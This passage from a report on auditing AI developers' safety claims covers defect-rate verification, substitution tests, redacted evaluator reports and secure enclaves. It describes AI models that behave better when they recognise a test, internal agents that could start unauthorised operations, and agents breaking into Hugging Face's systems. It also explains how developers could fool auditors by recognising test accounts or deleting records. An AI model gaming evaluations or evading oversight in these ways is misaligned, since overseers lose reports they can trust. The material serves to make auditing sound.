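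None of this can show that the developer committed to all of its records, as Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the developer had records of 1,000 severe defects and deleted 950 of those records before it computed any codes. Every code would still match, and the remaining 50 defects would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, low enough to pass even the 3.14-million-output plan at least 95% of the time. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which uses sealed records to check how a provider fine-tuned a customer's model, has a similar limit because a valid hash doesn't prove what happened before the provider saved the model.

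The auditor could compare the number of committed records with another count, such as the number of responses the developer billed for. But deleting 950 records out of 10 million would change the total by less than 0.01%, so the comparison would reveal the deletion only if the two counts otherwise agreed almost exactly. More frequent commitments would give the developer less time to find and delete defects, although an automatic grader might need only seconds to find them.

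It would help more if the developer sent a signed code with every response as a receipt. Any customer whose record later went missing could then prove that it had existed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) already has the provider return a commitment with each response. That commitment fixes the model's internal scores for possible next words rather than the conversation, but the provider could send a receipt for the conversation in the same way.

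Without receipts, the auditor can collect its own evidence by signing up for hidden test accounts as an ordinary customer and privately saving the defective responses it gets. Once the developer has committed to its records, the auditor asks it to open the records of those responses. If the developer has deleted a share f of its defective records at random and the auditor has saved k defective responses, the chance that at least one of their records is missing is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 60 saved responses and 5% of defective records deleted, that is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

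Small deletions are harder to catch, but they lower the reported rate less. If the developer deleted 1% of its defects, the rate would barely change, and the auditor would need about 300 saved responses for a 95% chance of noticing. To halve the rate, the developer would have to delete about half of its defects, and the auditor would then have a 97% chance of noticing with only five saved responses.

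If 1 response in 100,000 has a severe defect, an auditor would have to send about 6 million ordinary prompts to collect 60 defective responses, so it would need prompts designed to provoke defects. At failure rates like the 18 to 29% on OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts, about 200 to 330 such prompts would be enough. The auditor would then have to remove these conversations before estimating the rate.

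Such prompts can also reveal which accounts belong to the auditor. If the developer recognises all of them, it can keep every test record and delete records of defects only from real customers' accounts, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to zero. If it recognises 50 of the 60 test responses, the other 10 give a 40% chance. An auditor who didn't realise the accounts had been recognised would take a clean result as evidence that the records were complete. The accounts therefore need different payment methods, locations and sign-up dates, and many ordinary conversations. Copies of responses kept by real customers are harder for the developer to identify. For example, a hospital that keeps its AI-written summaries in patients' charts could let an auditor match them against the vendor's logs.

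The formula also assumes that the developer deletes defects at random. If the developer instead deletes the conversations of people who complained, test accounts that never complain won't reveal the deletions, so some test accounts should complain.

A missing record doesn't prove dishonesty either. If the logging system loses 1% of records by accident, at least one of the 60 defective responses will be missing 45% of the time. The auditor can allow for this by also saving acceptable responses and comparing how often each kind is missing. If 3 of 60 defective responses were missing but none of 600 acceptable ones, accidental losses would produce that pattern less than once in 1,000 times.

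### Whether customers get the model that the auditor tested

Many published rates come from tests of a model rather than from records of customer use, so they are only useful if customers get the same model. A provider might serve a compressed version to save money, send some requests to an older model, or change the system prompt. Suppose the audited model produces 0.5 severe defects per 100,000 responses, but the developer sends 5% of its traffic to an older model that produces 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is about 1.5 per 100,000, three times the audited rate.

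The simplest check is to run a customer's prompt through the audited model again and compare the new answer with the original. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* notes that a word-by-word comparison works if the hardware is the same and the model always picks the most likely next word. Chatbots usually pick words partly at random, so the answers can differ even when both come from the audited model, and the auditor needs a statistical test.

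Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. For each token, a word or part of a word, they take the surprise s (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the token), the surprise H that the model would expect on average at that point, and the variance σ². The score for the whole response is

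z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²)

An honest provider may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are. That tends to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual responses with unusually high scores. The test therefore picks the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero, then counts the responses whose z is still above 3. It flags the provider if that count exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

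In simulated audits of 26 services that appeared to offer two openly available models honestly, the test wrongly flagged no service more than 6.9% of the time. When another model's responses replaced 10% of the answers to 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. On long answers from the version on the developer's own platform, it never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests, and it detected a 25% substitution at most 7% of the time even with 400 requests. This weakness matters for safety audits because a developer that has its newest model audited may well leave some customers on the previous one.

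The test also flagged 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones when a service openly added its own standing instructions. A buyer checking for fraud might consider these false alarms, but a safety auditor would want to know about the instructions because they can change how the model behaves.

The auditor needs the advertised model's weights to calculate the scores. Anyone can calculate them for an open model, but the developer of a closed model has to give the auditor access. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared several kinds of substitution test and found that tests relying on text alone withstand some forms of evasion but not others. Tests that use the model's word probabilities offer stronger guarantees, if the provider reveals those probabilities.

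A provider could also evade a test by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance, and the auditor sends queries as an ordinary user. The auditor identifies itself only after receiving the answers, then demands a proof of how closely they match the hashed model. Remote attestation could link an answer to a model more directly, using a message signed by the hardware.

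### Systems that behave better during a test

Volkswagen passed emissions tests with cars that behaved differently on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing a "defeat device" in about half a million diesel cars. This software recognised a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

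The laboratories had tested real Volkswagens and measured their emissions correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times. Even with a discrepancy that large, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year before it confessed.

An AI developer could do the same by switching on stricter filters for accounts it suspects belong to auditors. Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model may also behave differently during tests without anyone having programmed it to. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some behave better when they classify an interaction as a test. A developer could therefore report its test results honestly and still understate the rate its customers experience.

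In real conversations the model has no test to recognise, which is a strong reason to prefer rates based on them. An auditor that has to write its own prompts can model them on real requests and check whether the defect rate rises as the prompts become more realistic. A rise would suggest that results from the artificial prompts are too optimistic.

Even if the auditor tested the system fairly, it may soon change. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a change to the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Only the highest of their four assurance levels could rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

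### Estimating a rate from public outputs

When a product's outputs are public, outsiders can sometimes estimate the rate of unsafe ones without the developer's records. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over about 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the full set and estimated that Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

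Those figures are less exact than they look. Sampling error alone puts the first total between about 2.97 and 3.03 million, and the second between about 19,000 and 28,000. Grading errors could matter more for the images of children, which are much rarer. A grader with a specificity of 99.8% would wrongly flag about 40 of the 20,000 images, so the estimate depends on how carefully people reviewed the flags.

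*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported a separate estimate by The New York Times. The newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's share was 65%, but it also counted men and children. The sampling error for CCDH's sample is less than one percentage point, so it can't explain the gap.

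A third count shows how much the result for children could vary. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports on 20,000 images collected from 25 December to 1 January for the research group AI Forensics. Thirty of them, or 0.15%, showed young women or girls who looked 18 or younger in minimal clothing, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The dates and definitions differed, and Bouchaud doesn't claim that the results apply beyond the images collected. But applying the lower share to CCDH's total would give about 7,000 images instead of 23,000.

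CCDH's broad definition included realistic images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and CCDH didn't look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with images that Grok invented from a text description. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) appeared in June, IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* lost that distinction by describing CCDH's figure as 3 million "sexualized deepfakes".

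The counts were also incomplete, because they covered images that Grok's account posted on X but not those that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website. The Times took its total from an analytics company that collects posts on X and could miss any that disappeared before it collected them. Grok had posted only 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge, so the share measured during the surge may be a poor guide to an ordinary week.

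Despite these weaknesses, the estimates established that the problem was enormous, and they did not require xAI's cooperation. The method would be far less useful for most chatbots, because their conversations are private. It also works much better for common defects than for rare ones.

Outside tests can also check figures that a company supplies. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has received X's first quarterly report on how quickly it reviews users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content. X had promised an average of 24 hours or less, and its figures meet that target. Ofcom plans to cross-check those figures against its own tests. If Ofcom staff reported some content through ordinary accounts, they would know exactly when each report arrived and could look for it in X's data.

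## Confidential inspection and redacted reports

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok's account posted them publicly. Checking a defect rate for private conversations requires examining the developer's records. In a confidential inspection, an auditor examines the secret evidence, and the public gets the auditor's conclusion and any evidence the developer is willing to release.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but considers some of the relevant information useful to malicious actors and some of it commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It therefore lets outside evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares this to bank supervision, in which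 regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. For one thing, a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic picked its evaluators.

Readers can't repeat the inspection, so they have to judge the conclusion by the conditions the auditor worked under. An auditor could write "the evidence supports the claimed rate" after six months with the logs or after an afternoon of viewing slides. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor could see, whom it could question, how long it had, and who could cut or block its report.

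### Scales for assurance and access

In January 2026, two groups proposed scales that would make such differences easier to see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The highest level is not yet feasible, so no current audit can fully rule out deception. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the levels were the founding framework of AVERI, which Miles Brundage launched that month after leading policy research at OpenAI.

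In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a separate scale for how much an evaluator can see. At access level 1, evaluators send prompts to the model, read its responses and receive minimal information about it. At level 2, they get a partial view of the model's workings and substantial information about it. At level 3, they can examine the model's internals fully, and the company gives them comprehensive information.

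To verify a defect rate, an auditor needs access to the records more than deep access to the model. The number of severe defects that reached the invented developer's customers in October depends on what those customers asked, so an auditor at level 3 could not learn it from the model's weights alone. With a random sample of October's responses and a good grader, an auditor could estimate the rate without seeing the weights.

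### METR's reviews and pilot

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked under several versions of these terms. Its reviews concern catastrophic risks rather than everyday defects, but they show what an evaluator can publish after seeing evidence withheld from readers.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal team, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, so that readers could see which parts they had to take on trust.

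For the next such report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions. Its criteria included how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public. This is useful because ordinary readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, so METR (2026) published two reviews in March 2026, one of the public version from 11 February and one of a document it had received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later document, and promised an updated review if any differences affected its opinions. An auditor of a defect rate should also name the version it checked, because otherwise a developer could change its definition of a severe defect and keep citing the auditor's approval.

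A reviewer with access may still find a developer's report inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took later changes into account and reached the same verdict.

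The terms were more restrictive when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR (2026) disclosed this in a note on independence but did not say there whether OpenAI had asked for changes.

METR's most ambitious attempt to reduce its reliance on company approval was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.

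METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but couldn't have made them highly robust.

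The public report opens with a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, no company had removed information important to METR's conclusions. A company that approves facts one at a time could release the reassuring ones and call the rest confidential, much as Milgrom's salesman could hide his worst data. The statement limits that tactic as long as the auditor recognises which of the withheld facts matter.

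METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR attributes these choices partly to needing good working relationships with the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

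Companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information. The report names four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

When vendors can withdraw from an audit silently, buyers lose useful information. Suppose 100 vendors sell hospital software, and half advertise false rates. Twenty vendors join an audit, ten of each kind. After the auditor uncovers the false rates, eight of the ten vendors responsible withdraw, and one honest vendor withdraws for unrelated reasons. If the auditor had published the list of participants at the start, buyers could infer that a vendor that withdrew had probably advertised a false rate, since eight of the nine had. With silent withdrawal, buyers can't distinguish those nine from the 80 that never joined. Of these 89 vendors, 48 advertise false rates, or 54%, barely more than the 50% buyers would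 have guessed without an audit.

METR may not have been able to recruit four competitors without offering this option. A later agreement could still let companies leave but allow the auditor to name those that had started.

### A report without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was redacted much more heavily. METR staff spent from 12 August to 29 October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw training metrics, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

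Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that this evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR judged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

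Readers could see some of the supporting evidence. METR published an estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which fits the overall conclusion. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

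Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

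McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but would justify far less secrecy about a defect rate. Learning that a chatbot had 90 severe defects in October would not help a rival build a better one.

METR published a companion piece on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In this review, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The company had the same right to redact in both cases, so readers can't tell from the contract alone how much a report leaves out.

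### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised them "employee-like access".

In private negotiations, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in an article carried by The Indian Express. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind AI companies already use, which can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

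Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and chose what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

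The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Editorial control over the reports wouldn't address this fear, because an evaluator could pass secrets to a rival without publishing them.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who in their own organisation has access to confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and shows a model's outputs only to the researchers evaluating it. Under the agreement that Anthropic announced in October, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR also warns its staff that confirming they don't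 have access to something can reveal information. A redacted report can similarly reveal confidential information if it describes precisely what was removed.

More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, the evaluator METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports.

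Even without a veto, a company can influence a report through the records it provides. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

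The researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

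### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. A Reuters report in CNA describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and the kind of access an employee has.

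METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

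A first-tier evaluator's favourable report can still be good evidence about the claim it covers, but approval rights do more to bias the published reports as a whole. If ten evaluators each examine a claim and Anthropic blocks the three critical reports, readers see seven favourable ones and cannot tell that there were ten. Anthropic could avoid the suspicion that it is blocking reports by announcing each review when it begins, as it did with SecureBio's review.

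OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked the agreements to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, stored versions of models and discussions with the staff responsible.

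Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the individual terms. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI and will examine four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

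| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk-assessment teams, but no customer data or legally privileged material, and normally no model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | METR: records and model versions from one large training run. Transluce: selected models, alignment tests and results. Goodfire: model internals |
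| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027. No end dates reported for the others |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories that Anthropic fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models |
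| Right to contest redactions | Can question them publicly without revealing the content | Can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Can disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |
| Use of staff statements | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo establishes the finding independently | Assessors can ask OpenAI for statements about what they learn informally |

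Company attestation, in the last row, means the developer formally states that a fact is true, and the auditor may then cite it. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo must obtain an attestation or find its own evidence before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a good argument for this rule, since an employee can be wrong about another team's work, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that a remark over lunch doesn't. But the rule also lets the company decide whether to confirm the information most damaging to it, and readers may be told only that it declined, and not what the employee said.

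### Critics of OpenAI's terms and the dismissals

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

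Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, notes that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessment team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These limits apply before any redaction, so an auditor may never learn that a withheld document exists, whereas it has read any redacted document and can describe it.

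METR also received a narrower task than it had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had planned a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, whereas the agreed assessment covers one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. Zvi considers the four projects worthwhile but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

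OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to Zvi, the company's ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

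The researchers regard the new terms as a retreat. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, external auditors were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. All three argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

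Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the rule on unapproved conversations would hinder an audit of a defect rate. Suppose an engineer knows that the developer's logs leave out a voice product with many severe defects. Under the rule, the employer would learn of the conversation before the engineer could tell the assessors. Private interviews, which METR had asked for, would let the assessors find out where to look and then obtain the records in the ordinary way, without having to quote the engineer.

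In Apollo's case, OpenAI cannot hide quite everything it wants, because Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding, report a refused attestation and explain the effect of a redaction. OpenAI could still hide the details, and it could hide an entire problem that lay outside the agreed scope.

### What an auditor could publish about a defect rate

For example, the developer with 10 million responses a month claims fewer than 1 severe defect per 100,000. Its auditor has checked October's responses and wants to publish some of the following sentences.

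| Sentence | Reason the developer might redact it | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| "We graded 3.14 million random responses and found 14 severe defects." | None that concerns customers, the model or total volume | With 95% confidence, the rate was below about 0.7 per 100,000, if the records were complete and the grading was accurate |
| "We graded 31.4% of the month's responses." | Together with the first sentence, it reveals the monthly volume | Very little more about the rate |
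| "The evidence supports the claim." | None | The auditor believes the claim, for reasons that the reader can't check |
| "We found no evidence that the claim is false." | None | Possibly almost nothing |
| "The developer redacted evidence that was important to our conclusion." | It could make readers suspicious | The conclusion depends on trust in the auditor |
| "The developer declined to attest to a statement about its grader." | It could make readers suspicious | The auditor heard something relevant about the grader that it couldn't confirm |

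The first sentence is the most valuable, and publishing it does the developer very little harm. A reader can repeat the calculation at a different confidence level. If the developer tried to redact the sentence, an auditor with the rights METR has at Anthropic could publicly ask why.

An auditor could report "We found no evidence that the claim is false" after checking 10,000 responses and finding no severe defects. But if the developer had 1,000 severe defects a month, ten times its claimed limit, a sample of that size would still contain none 37% of the time. An auditor should therefore always publish the sample size, even if the developer insists on removing nearly everything else.

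An auditor's statement that redactions mattered would be more useful if it included a range. The auditor might write that the publishable evidence alone is consistent with a rate between 0.4 and 2 per 100,000, and that it concluded from the redacted evidence that the rate is below 1 per 100,000. Readers would then know how much they were taking on trust. A hospital that could tolerate 2 per 100,000 wouldn't need to trust the auditor's reading of the redacted evidence.

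An auditor may also be able to investigate further after an attestation is refused. For example, an employee might have said that the developer's grader ignores missed allergies. The auditor could plant 200 responses that omit an allergy, and if the grader flagged none of them, its sensitivity to that defect would almost certainly be below 1.5%. Under terms like Apollo's, this would count as an independent finding. The developer might still redact the word "allergies", arguing that it reveals how the grader works. Buyers could learn from the remaining sentence, "the grader misses one type of severe defect", that they shouldn't rely on the rate, but a hospital would want to know which type.

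Even an auditor with METR's access at Anthropic might be unable to write the first sentence, because that access excludes customer data. The exclusion may matter little for METR's work on catastrophic risks, but customers' conversations are the main evidence for a defect rate, and without them the auditor couldn't regrade a random sample. It could check the arithmetic, inspect the grader and plant known defects, then report that the developer had counted its own grader's verdicts correctly. That report would be stronger than EY's opinion on Meta's figures, which gave no assurance about the labels, but the auditor wouldn't know how well the planted defects resembled the real ones.

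The restriction would matter less for tests of internal use. One claim Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which amounts to a rate of zero. The records come from the company's own staff and systems, so customers' privacy is less of an obstacle. However, even a sample of 300,000 internal records with no subversion attempts would support only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

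To check ordinary customer traffic, the developer could ask customers to let an auditor see their records. A hospital that wants a verified error rate has a reason to agree, and the auditor could grade the software's summaries on the hospital's computers. But the hospitals that agree may also be the ones that supervise the software most closely, so the auditor would have to state that the rate covers only those hospitals.

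## Proofs that keep the model and the logs secret

An auditor who isn't allowed to read customers' conversations could still have a computer grade them and release only the number of unsafe outputs. Two technologies can help stop the auditor from copying the logs and the developer from tampering with the grader or the count. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer, designed so that the computer's operator can't read or alter its contents. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a stated result without revealing anything else about the private inputs. Enclaves require much less computation, but their users have to trust the company that made the chip.

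### How a secure enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. For the developer with 10 million responses a month, an audit could go like this:

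1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs a grader over the logs and counts the defects.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes. This signed message is the remote attestation. It includes a fresh random number from the party that asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old message as new.
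4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the program it approved. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, either party can work out the right hashes for itself.
5. If the hashes match, the developer sends in its encrypted logs and the auditor its encrypted grader. Only this enclave can decrypt them.
6. The program grades the logs, releases the count with a signed statement of which logs and grader it used, and shuts down.

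The auditor never sees the logs, and the developer never sees the grader. If either party also wants to hide some of its code, Trask and colleagues suggest restricting that code to a list of approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar system for an AI model that a funding agency uses to score research proposals against a secret rubric. The attestation shows that the agency used the declared model and rubric on an unaltered proposal and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but it doesn't show that the score was fair.

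### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a working prototype built at the University of Cambridge. The design has three stages. An enclave can first compress a model to a manageable size and attest that the small version came from the large one. A second enclave then tests the model and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. In service, the model runs in a third enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs each response. This gives customers evidence that a response came from the model with the published score, which an audit of the model alone can't provide.

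The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
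| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

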